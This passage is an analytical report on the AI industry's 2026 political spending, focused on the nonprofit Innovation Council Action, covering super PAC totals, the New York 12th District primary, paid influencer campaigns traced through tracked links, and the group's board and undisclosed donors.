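For the first two networks, the spending columns cover independent expenditures in federal races, and the mid-June figures are Irwin's, from the Transformer article. Five days later, an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026) put Leading the Future's spending at $23.5 million, so Irwin's figure for that network looks sound.

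### Money promised, raised and passed along

Nearly all of Leading the Future's disclosed money came from three households. The *Leading the Future* page of White's Citation Needed tracker lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman together. The last of these gifts arrived in February 2026, the month before Innovation Council Action launched.

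The network itself claimed much more, announcing in April that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, as Axios reported. Some of the difference must have gone to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which had about $50 million in cash before the election, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The rest may include money the nonprofit had already spent, or pledges, which can fall through. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

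Leading the Future passes its money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It sent each of them $10 million between December and February, according to Transformer, and each another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Adding up the receipts of all three committees would therefore count that $40 million twice. Citation Needed's latest total for the network, $80.8 million, seems to include a small amount of double counting. It includes $5.5 million raised by Think Big, but Transformer's *Think Big* shows only $500,000 from a donor outside the network. The table uses the $75.8 million in Citation Needed's *Networks*, from July.

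Public First Action's $80 million is harder to check because the figure comes from the nonprofit itself, as reported in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's $20 million was the only gift from a named donor. Brad Carson told Fortune (2026) that another $30 million had come from nongovernmental organizations. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. The nonprofit still gave more than $23 million to its two partisan super PACs, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. If it kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from donors whose names are not public.

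Those transfers are relevant to Innovation Council Action because Public First Action is also a 501(c)(4), and its money for federal races could still be traced. Transformer shows $18.5 million of independent expenditures by Jobs and Democracy PAC as of 1 December, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* shows $7.9 million. These add up to the $26.4 million in the table.

Meta's super PACs had spent little of their money by June. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* reports more than $65 million in at least four of them. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, counted $1.9 million of spending by 22 June and listed the two largest committees, with $45 million and $20 million, as dormant. Meta's committees work mostly in state races, which FEC totals leave out. ProPublica's July page *Forge the Future Project* shows that one of them, which works in Texas,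 had raised $2.8 million and spent $1.4 million.

Innovation Council Action was quiet in June too, but Meta's money was on the record, and no filing shows that the group had any.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive AI contest of the year was the Democratic primary on 23 June in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state Assembly member, ran for the seat of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. Bores had been an engineer at Palantir, a data analysis company, and had pushed through the RAISE Act, one of the first state AI safety laws. NOTUS called him Leading the Future's first target.

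The contest escalated late. In early June, Transformer showed $4.2 million from Think Big against Bores and $3 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC in support. Two smaller committees, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had added about $2.5 million for Bores. A week before the vote, Fortune put the Public First network's spending on the race at more than $6 million. Its final total was $15 million, against $8.2 million from Think Big. (Sledge counted $21.3 million for the two networks together, about $2 million less than Transformer's current figures.)

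Leading the Future opened with an advertisement attacking Bores's support for AI regulation. According to Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group critical of the industry, later advertisements from Think Big tied Bores to Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. The attack was awkward for a network whose donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, but it probably made sense in a Manhattan Democratic primary, where voters were more likely to care about deportations than about an AI disclosure law.

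The network also avoided the subject of AI in other races. In Illinois, Think Big praised two former members of Congress for voting for the Affordable Care Act. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" in an ad that never explicitly mentioned AI.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the district will still send a supporter of AI rules. Public First's side, which backed Bores, spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. The race accounted for 57 percent of the Public First super PACs' spending on federal candidates in the cycle, and 22 percent of Leading the Future's total. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Fortune (2026) after the primary that it was "still pretty early" to call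 either side's strategy a success or a failure.

It's unclear whether the $8.2 million in attacks caused Bores's loss, because they also let him run as the candidate AI billionaires feared and drew in $15 million to help him. The result does show that the side that spends more on an AI candidate doesn't always win.

### What happened in November

After New York, both networks became more cautious. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, by Sledge's count, but only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by 29 October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money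 in politics was clearly not working.

The South Carolina Senate race was the only competitive November race on which Leading the Future spent heavily. The network spent $5.2 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, across a primary runoff and the general election. About half of it came from Building the Future, a super PAC that Build American AI had launched to support candidates who favored its data center agenda. According to Transformer, this committee spent money on no one else. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reported.

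Other AI groups had little more success. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Most of the money in that tally came from crypto, including $64 million in Ohio's Senate race alone, so it is weaker evidence about AI spending than the headline suggests. The AI examples are smaller. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $1 million on the losing Republican in Michigan's Senate race and $810,000 on Susan Collins, who lost in Maine.

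Public First described the results as "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Its own record was mixed. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but Marques lost in November.

None of this shows that AI money changed who won, or that it backfired. Democrats took control of Congress, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), and Republicans lost Senate races in states where AI groups had spent almost nothing, such as Kansas, where they spent $81,000. Graham might well have lost even if Leading the Future had spent nothing. The network's victories in safe seats don't show its influence either, since those candidates would have won anyway. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) makes this point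 about Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modeled itself. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Outside money can also influence politicians by frightening them, even if it doesn't change any election result. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' power in Congress depends on lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November losses weakened it. Innovation Council Action's scorecard relied on the same kind of fear. A group that punished Republicans for defying Trump on AI would have differed from Leading the Future, the industry's main network, which spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and nothing opposing them.

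### Did Innovation Council Action spend anything before election day?

No known federal record shows the group spending money on a candidate before 3 November. Irwin found no such spending in June, and neither did Hashim three days after the election. White attributes none of the money in the 12 decided races to the group, but White's list excludes primaries and safe seats, and White was not looking for the group in particular.

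Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC backed by tech workers, had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June but spent $612,000 on one House race in North Carolina. Innovation Council Action could have matched that spending with less than one percent of its announced budget.

### Did Trump's AI donors already have MAGA Inc.?

The group may have been absent because the donors it needed already had other places to give. Brockman gave $25 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. and was its largest donor of 2025, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), an article on a public relations trade site. He and his wife gave the same amount to Leading the Future. Andreessen had also backed Trump.

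Donors could seek Trump's gratitude most directly by giving to MAGA Inc., whose public donor list Trump's team presumably reads, and could influence AI policy by giving to Leading the Future, which had staff, a record and affiliates in both parties. Innovation Council Action offered to serve both purposes, but it was soliciting a very small group of people who had already given to both of the other groups. Leading the Future's disclosed receipts hardly grew after March, so even it may have run out of donors willing to write eight-figure checks.

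The overlap could also explain why no new super PAC appeared. Through Gantt, MAGA Inc.'s treasurer, the people around the group already had access to a large super PAC, so they may have seen little reason to create another.

A good argument against this explanation is that Innovation Council Action would have been the better choice for some donors, because secrecy had become more valuable. After Brockman's gifts became known, a boycott campaign called QuitGPT said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. A nonprofit that hid its donors would have suited an AI executive who wanted to help Trump without losing customers, and neither super PAC could offer that secrecy. MAGA Inc. also didn't have to spend a donor's money on AI.

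One guess is that donors turned the group down because they had already given to MAGA Inc. That would fit the small number of donors and the timing of their gifts, but no donor has said so publicly.

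## What did the group do after June 2026?

Innovation Council Action became more active in the second half of 2026. It sponsored a policy event in August, its director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist in late October, and it posted regularly on X. It did all of this openly, but Model Republic, the publication of an AI advocacy group called the Midas Project, has argued that influencers were also taking money to spread Innovation Council Action's message, mostly without disclosing it. There is good evidence that somebody paid influencers, but only circumstantial evidence that it was Innovation Council Action.

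### An event, a lobbyist and a lot of videos

The group sponsored the August event with Breitbart News, a right-wing outlet with many readers among Trump's supporters. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke there, according to Hashim. Breitbart was a sensible partner because the group had to win over lawmakers as well as conservatives who distrusted AI. Michael's appearance suggests that the administration was still on good terms with the group almost five months after Sacks endorsed it, but it doesn't suggest much more, since officials speak at plenty of sponsored events.

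Nicholas Elliott, the group's director of government affairs, registered as a lobbyist about a week before the election. Federal law generally allows 45 days to register after lobbying begins, so if the group met that deadline, the work that required registration started no earlier than mid-September. Elliott could have met officials before then without registering, because an employee who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying doesn't have to register.

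Members of Congress usually spend the last weeks before an election campaigning, so the group was probably preparing for the lame-duck session after the vote. That session became more important once Democrats had won, because a bill to override state AI laws on the White House's terms would be harder to pass from January. Lobbying also costs far less than an advertising campaign, which would suit a group short of money, although a rich group would want a lobbyist too.

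On X, the group posted videos of skeptics of AI regulation, including Sacks and Jensen Huang, the longtime head of the chipmaker Nvidia. After AI companies called on the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, the group repeated Sacks's warning that this would lead to "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The usual fear is that the biggest companies will accept rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

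The fight the group had started in March was mainly against state laws and the politicians who defended them. By the autumn it was also arguing against some of the leading AI companies. That may have made fundraising harder, since executives at those companies might be reluctant to give money to a group that opposed what their companies were asking for.

### The backlash against AI safety advocates

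The argument over a slowdown had intensified sharply on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that they had resigned from Anthropic. According to Johnston's (2026) Model Republic article, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, the thread had 173 million views by 25 September. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and many lawmakers called for regulation.

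Opponents responded almost immediately, calling people who warned about AI "doomers", describing them as woke and linking them to effective altruism. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account that said America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". The group had used much the same word for worries about AI on web pages it later took down.

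Johnston investigated whether the criticism was sincere skepticism or a coordinated campaign with links to the industry and the White House. Using keyword searches and AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the criticism, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. In four of these, critics called effective altruism a "doomer cult", connected AI safety to the "woke left", argued that existing liability laws could take the place of new regulation, and criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks that an essay by Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier", probably drew the critics' attention to METR.

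Johnston concluded that an "overlapping web of accounts" had produced and amplified much of the criticism, and named Innovation Council Action as part of it. Johnston also named the White House, the *All-In* podcast, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, and Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit that opposes AI regulation and does not name its donors. Innovation Council Action and Leading the Future had competed for the same donors and disagreed about helping Democrats, but in September they were attacking the same people.

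The study is good evidence that the group joined the backlash, but much weaker evidence of coordination. Johnston looked for accounts making these arguments, which helps to identify the loudest critics but can't show how much of the wider public's hostility came from people with ties to the industry. The sudden rise in posts doesn't establish coordination either, because a thread that millions had seen would have provoked replies whether or not anybody organized them.

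The critics also didn't need a shared script from the group, because they could have picked up the argument from Sacks, who had been making similar ones in public for months. The previous November, more than four months before the group launched, Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune, in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that Sacks was blaming hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a $1 billion plot to brainwash the public.

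Johnston also found heavy posting by critics with no known ties to the industry, among them Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who dismissed fears about AI safety as industry hype. These people presumably believed what they wrote, and some of the accounts closer to the industry probably did too.

Johnston is not neutral, since the Midas Project is on the other side of this dispute. Johnston's article concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to warn people about AI, but objects that the critics accuse safety advocates of running a bought campaign while running something similar themselves. In the group's case, the posts in this study don't support the "bought" part of that charge. The group was arguing for its own cause from its own account, as advocacy groups normally do, and readers could see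 who was speaking even if they couldn't see who had funded the group.

### Did someone pay to spread the group's videos?

In a separate Model Republic article, Hashim says the Midas Project gathered evidence "suggesting" that a paid influencer campaign had amplified some of Innovation Council Action's social media videos. This accusation is more direct than Johnston's, and more serious because viewers would not have known that money was involved.

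If influencers took money to share Innovation Council Action's videos after June, somebody had become more serious about finding the group an audience. In June, its promotional video on YouTube had 15 views and no sign of paid promotion. The group is the obvious suspect because it had the most to gain, but a donor, an allied organization or the people who appeared in the videos could have paid instead. The group did not respond to Hashim's request for comment, so it did not deny the accusation. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because Hashim's article was mainly about the group's directors.

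Reporters found much firmer evidence about Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future. WIRED (2026) learned of its influencer campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited the article's author to take part. An agency staff member said the client wanted "a push to mention China and America" and the importance of beating China. Build American AI had supplied sample lines for creators. In one, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI, and the speaker fears for their children's personal data. Several other creators confirmed they had received similar offers.

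WIRED therefore had an offer, a script and a person at the agency who named the client. Hashim describes the evidence about Innovation Council Action only briefly and mentions nothing similar.

### How tracked links led to Urban Legend

On 16 November, Philip Dowdell published a third investigation in Model Republic. He concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money to promote a series of articles, most of them favorable to the AI industry. The campaigns had run for more than a year, and the latest ended on 10 November. Dowdell believes that Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, organized them.

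The evidence comes from the links in the posts. Influencers posted shortened links, which usually sent readers through an address at mycreator.studio before taking them to the article. The redirect was almost instant, so few readers would have noticed it. The mycreator.studio address contained a single code identifying both the influencer and the campaign, which let whoever ran the system count the readers each influencer sent.

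An intermediary was counting the clicks here, though the site that publishes an article normally does that itself. This makes sense if the intermediary was paying influencers for results. Urban Legend did pay that way. An archived copy of its web app from December 2023 contains an agreement under which creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning actions such as a click, a sign-up or a donation.

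Two clues connect mycreator.studio to the firm. In 2022, WIRED identified another domain that Urban Legend used in its campaigns, and Dowdell found that links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. One creator who had told WIRED about a contract with Urban Legend used links of this type. Many of the links also ended at pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the traffic source. Dowdell found no links that listed another source without also listing "urban_legend".

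Kaya Jones, who had shared more than 100 of the tracked links, some of them about AI, came close to admitting she was a paid influencer. She posted "Wanna be a paid influencer?" with a referral link to Urban Legend's website. The firm declined to comment.

All this makes it very likely that the influencers were working with Urban Legend, but it doesn't show how much each of them earned. If the firm still paid by results, a post that nobody clicked on might have earned nothing.

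### What were the influencers promoting?

Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with links that passed through mycreator.studio. Most had nothing to do with AI, but they included at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, each promoting a different web page. The most common of these attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and disloyal to the administration or defended the administration's policy on China and AI chips. One promoted article praised Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Only three campaigns took a cautious view of AI. Urban Legend appears to have many clients, and some of its campaigns contradict each other, so two campaigns it ran did not necessarily have the same client.

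Somebody may have paid for some of the articles as well as the posts. The news site Trending Politics labeled four of its five articles in these campaigns as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, published an unsigned piece supporting the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours. Another site, Lyceum, launched in June 2026, and every unsigned policy editorial it ran in its first two months appeared in one of the firm's campaigns. None of the three sites responded to Dowdell's requests for comment.

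Influencers had posted suspiciously similar messages about AI before. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* describes a burst of posts in January 2026 against a bill that several Republican committee chairs had co-sponsored. The posts began the day after Trump formally approved the H200 sales. Two of them contained the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI", which suggests that their writers had copied from a common text but doesn't prove that anyone paid them.

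Paid political posting was common in 2026, so it would not have been unusual for an AI advocacy group to hire influencers. This makes Dowdell's account easier to believe. Linzer and colleagues describe social media creators who posted "oddly similar" messages supporting a Senate candidate in Kentucky, and bot accounts based in India that posted interviews with Michigan voters for a fee.

### The link to Innovation Council Action

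Dowdell connects some of the campaigns to Innovation Council Action, partly because they promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. Schachtel also appears to run a newsletter called The Dossier, which has taken the same side. Its article *Astroturf and EA Dollars* criticizes an organization that presents itself as a nonpartisan social movement on AI, calling it "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign, that effective altruists built to win over conservatives. It's not clear whether influencers promoted this article, but it shows that the two sides were accusing each other of much the same thing.

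Schachtel is the group's policy adviser, so if influencers are taking money to share Schachtel's articles, it is reasonable to ask whether the group is paying them. But Schachtel also had reasons unrelated to the group to want readers. Urban Legend counted sign-ups as well as clicks, so a writer or publisher could have used it to find subscribers. Another organization might have paid because it liked an article. The codes in the links identified the influencer and the campaign, but not the client.

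The dates also suggest that other clients were involved. When the campaigns started, more than a year before November 2026, Innovation Council Action had little or no public presence and was only beginning to raise money, so it probably didn't pay for the earliest ones.

The evidence is again stronger against Build American AI than against Innovation Council Action. One influencer's post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI. Dowdell claims only that some campaigns "shared connections" with Innovation Council Action, and that careful wording fits the evidence.

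Together, the promotion of the group's videos and of its adviser's articles makes it plausible, perhaps more likely than not, that the group paid influencers, but does not prove it. Both claims come from Model Republic, so they are not independent, although Dowdell has published the data on the tracked links for others to check.

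## Who runs the group, and who pays for it?

Two senior executives at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm that Sacks founded in 2017, sit on Innovation Council Action's three-member board. Hashim reported this on 6 November, citing a company filing in Utah, and called it the clearest sign yet of Sacks's ties to the group. No donor to the group is publicly known.

| Person | Role in the group | Other roles |
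|---|---|---|
| Taylor Budowich | public leader | former head of MAGA Inc.; White House deputy chief of staff until September 2025 |
| Mark Woolway | board member | president of Craft Ventures |
| Brian Murray | board member | partner and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures |
| Chris Applegate | board member | apparently a fundraiser for Vice President JD Vance |
| Charles Gantt | officer and board member in April 2026 | treasurer of MAGA Inc. |
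| Nicholas Elliott | director of government affairs, a staff job | registered lobbyist |
| Jordan Schachtel | senior policy adviser | appears to run The Dossier, a newsletter |
| David Sacks | none known | founder of Craft Ventures; adviser to Trump |

### The Utah filing

Hashim describes the filing only as "recent" and does not reproduce it. Utah treats company registration information as public record, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Annual Report / Renewal Form* (2021), so other reporters can check the names. Craft did not dispute the names when Hashim asked for comment.

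Budowich announced the group, but his name is not on the filing. That doesn't mean he has left. An officer of a Utah nonprofit need not be a director, according to *Start Your Utah Nonprofit*, a guide from Harbor Compliance, a company that handles such paperwork. Budowich could be the group's chief executive or a consultant without a seat on the board. A nonprofit's board normally appoints its officers and oversees its budget, so he would then answer, at least on paper, to Woolway, Murray and Applegate.

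Gantt is missing too, although Transformer described Gantt as an officer and director at the time of the April filings. The simplest explanation is that the board changed between April and November. Gantt files for several committees and may have held a seat only while the group was getting started. But Irwin did not list the rest of the April board, so the three current directors may already have been serving with Gantt.

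Hashim's article doesn't establish when the Craft executives joined the board, and the timing matters. If they were on it by March, Sacks endorsed a group that his own colleagues helped to direct, and the launch reports did not mention it. If they joined over the summer, they may have come to rescue a stalled group, which would fit its busier autumn.

### Does Sacks control the group?

A Craft spokesperson told Hashim that the firm "is not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards "in their personal capacity". Neither the group nor the White House answered Hashim's questions.

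Craft's denial covers only the firm. It does not rule out donations from Sacks, Woolway or Murray personally, or from a company that Craft has invested in. The firm may have no formal role in the group, but that may mean little in practice because Woolway and Murray hold two of the three board seats. Unless the group's bylaws require more than a simple majority, they could replace Budowich or change how the group spends its money.

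The filing does not show that Sacks tells them what to do. They could have joined because they share his views on regulation, as many venture capitalists do. Still, it is hard to believe that his firm's president and chief operating officer both joined the board of a group he had championed without his knowing. Sacks had also reportedly discussed the idea with Budowich in the summer of 2025. He very probably approves of their role and could influence the group if he wanted to, but we can only guess whether he does.

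### The dispute over Sacks's investments

Sacks's business interests were controversial before the group launched. As White House AI and crypto czar, he was a special government employee, a temporary status that lets people from industry advise the government while keeping outside work. These employees often receive ethics waivers that let them work on policy that could affect their own investments.

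Sacks sold some holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". She criticized them for lacking the objective analysis needed to show that the public would benefit.

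Sacks declined to speak to NPR but defended himself on *All-In*. He said he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had "actually cost me a lot of money". He noted that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and said it had found no conflicts of interest among his firm's investments. He said he hired a defamation law firm to write to The New York Times while it was investigating his holdings, and he accused the paper of ignoring facts that didn't suit its story. The Times stood by its reporting.

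The ethics office's approval is a good answer to the charge that Sacks broke the rules, but a weaker one to the charge that he stood to gain from his own policies, since he could lose money on the shares he sold and still profit from those he kept. The figure of 400 investments doesn't settle whether he stood to gain either, because "ties to AI" could describe almost any software company by 2025. NPR also reported that most of the state laws Sacks wanted to override dealt with deepfakes or transparency, and those laws may cost many of the companies little.

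Critics on the left and right faulted Sacks for different reasons. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering Trump's AI policy to benefit industry. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that Sacks's conflicts of interest troubled him less than his judgment, and that Sacks ignored public safety. Bannon had also joined other conservatives in opposing Sacks on copyright. Sacks had warned that American AI firms "would be crippled" in the race with China without fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, according to a New York Post article quoted on Currier's ethics blog (2026).

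The filing extends this dispute to Innovation Council Action. Woolway and Murray help run a firm with hundreds of AI-linked investments and also direct a nonprofit that lobbies for lighter regulation of AI. As private citizens, they need no waiver to do both. Their firm has an ordinary business reason to share the group's view of "regulatory capture", since a venture capital firm does badly if new rules favor large companies over the start-ups it owns. Woolway and Murray may also sincerely believe the argument.

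By the time the group launched, Sacks had left the czar post for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he now chairs, according to Hashim. The council advises the president and does not make rules, so Sacks probably has less formal power over policy than before. But he still has access to Trump and to some of the richest people in the industry. Popular Information reported that Trump also appointed Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to the council in late March. Few people were better placed than Sacks to introduce the group to donors, though there is no evidence that he did.

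### A fundraiser close to Vance

Applegate's place on the board may be a better clue to the group's finances than the Craft executives' places are. Hashim writes that Applegate "appears to be" the founder of GrigsbyApplegate, a political consulting and fundraising firm. Vance listed Applegate as part of his finance team in 2022, the year he ran for the Senate, and the Times reported in April 2026 that Applegate "oversees" Vance's relationships with donors.

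Hashim is right to hedge the identification, which seems to rest on matching a name. If it is correct, the group has a director who raises money from wealthy Republicans for a living. That would help any political nonprofit, especially one that had announced a $100 million budget without showing that it had the funds.

Applegate's seat on the board does not show that Vance is involved. Political consultants usually have several clients, and Applegate could have joined through Sacks, through Budowich, or out of interest in the subject. One possible motive is the 2028 presidential election, in which Vance is widely expected to run. A fundraiser who meets AI donors through the group could approach them again for a campaign. But no one has reported that Vance had any part in choosing the board.

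### Budowich and anonymous money

Budowich was a senior adviser to Trump's 2020 campaign and chief of staff to Donald Trump Jr. In the 2024 election he ran the main super PAC supporting Trump and Securing American Greatness, an allied nonprofit that did not disclose its donors. Popular Information calls the super PAC MAGA Inc., while the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls it MAGA Inc.'s predecessor. Reporters expected Innovation Council Action to build a similar pairing of a super PAC and a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors.

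The Brennan Center found that Securing American Greatness transferred $13.8 million to the super PAC in a single year. Budowich was working in the White House by then. Anonymous sources claimed the two organizations had raised $400 million together, but the Brennan Center could not verify this.

With that record, Budowich could plausibly have promised about $100 million of donors' money. But he raised money in 2024 to put Trump back in the White House, which is easier to sell to Trump's supporters than a campaign about AI regulation.

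In November 2021 the House's January 6th Select Committee (2021) subpoenaed Budowich for documents and testimony. According to its letter, he had asked a 501(c)(4) nonprofit to run radio and social media advertisements urging people to attend Trump's rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, held shortly before the attack on the Capitol. The committee said it had reason to believe that he had directed about $200,000 to the nonprofit to pay for the advertisements, from a source unknown to the nonprofit.

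The money came from Julie Jenkins Fancelli, an heir to the Publix supermarket fortune, according to Popular Information. Mother Jones quotes a message from Budowich, "Have big money for the rally on the 6th", and reports that this exchange led to millions of dollars in funding from Fancelli for groups planning rallies on 5 and 6 January. Budowich also suggested, in a message to the fundraiser Caroline Wren, that Trump end his speech by telling the crowd to march on the Capitol.

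Advertising a rally is legal, and the committee's letter did not accuse Budowich of a crime. He sued to keep his bank records from the committee, but lost. In his *Amended Complaint* (2022), he objected that JPMorgan had handed the records over on Christmas Eve, leaving him no meaningful chance to challenge the subpoena in court first, and that the bank would not tell him whether it had produced records from after 23 November 2021, the date of the subpoena.

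The rally advertising is relevant to Innovation Council Action because it shows that Budowich has experience keeping a donor's name from the public, though the secrecy failed once investigators could obtain bank records. The advertising has no direct connection to AI policy.

### Who gave the money?

Budowich told Bloomberg at the launch that he did not plan to name the group's donors, as Birnbaum reported. The law does not require him to, and no credible account of who they are has appeared since.

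Popular Information said in its headline that the "AI industry" had chosen Budowich to run the campaign, and its article described him as having a "boatload of AI cash", but the publication acknowledged in the same article that there was no information about the group's donors. AI executives or investors are a reasonable guess, since they have the most to gain from the group's policies, but some of the money could equally have come from Trump's usual donors, who may care more about pleasing the president than about AI.

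Other groups' records don't show who funds Innovation Council Action. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a September report from a group that favors stricter campaign finance rules, counts more than $180 million in gifts to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among the donors. The total is evidence of how much AI donors were willing to spend on politics, but not that any of the money reached Innovation Council Action. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, for instance, went to a group on the opposite side from Innovation Council Action in the argument over state laws.

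Model Republic does not report any payment from Nvidia to the group, though readers might suspect one because the group posted videos of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Model Republic found that some of the influencer campaigns it linked to Urban Legend also promoted a Huang interview and Nvidia's letter on open-weights AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. But the group could have promoted Huang simply because he agreed with it.

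The directors are more plausible donors, because American nonprofits often expect board members to give money or help raise it. If Craft's statement is accurate, the firm is not a donor, but nobody has reported asking Woolway, Murray or Applegate whether they contributed personally.

The donors' names could still become public. If another nonprofit made a grant to the group, that nonprofit's tax return should list it. A donor could also go public, or a former employee could talk. Democrats will run the House committees from January 2027, and a committee could subpoena the group's bank, as the January 6 committee did with Budowich's. The subpoena would need a legitimate legislative purpose, such as writing new disclosure rules, and the group would probably fight it in court.
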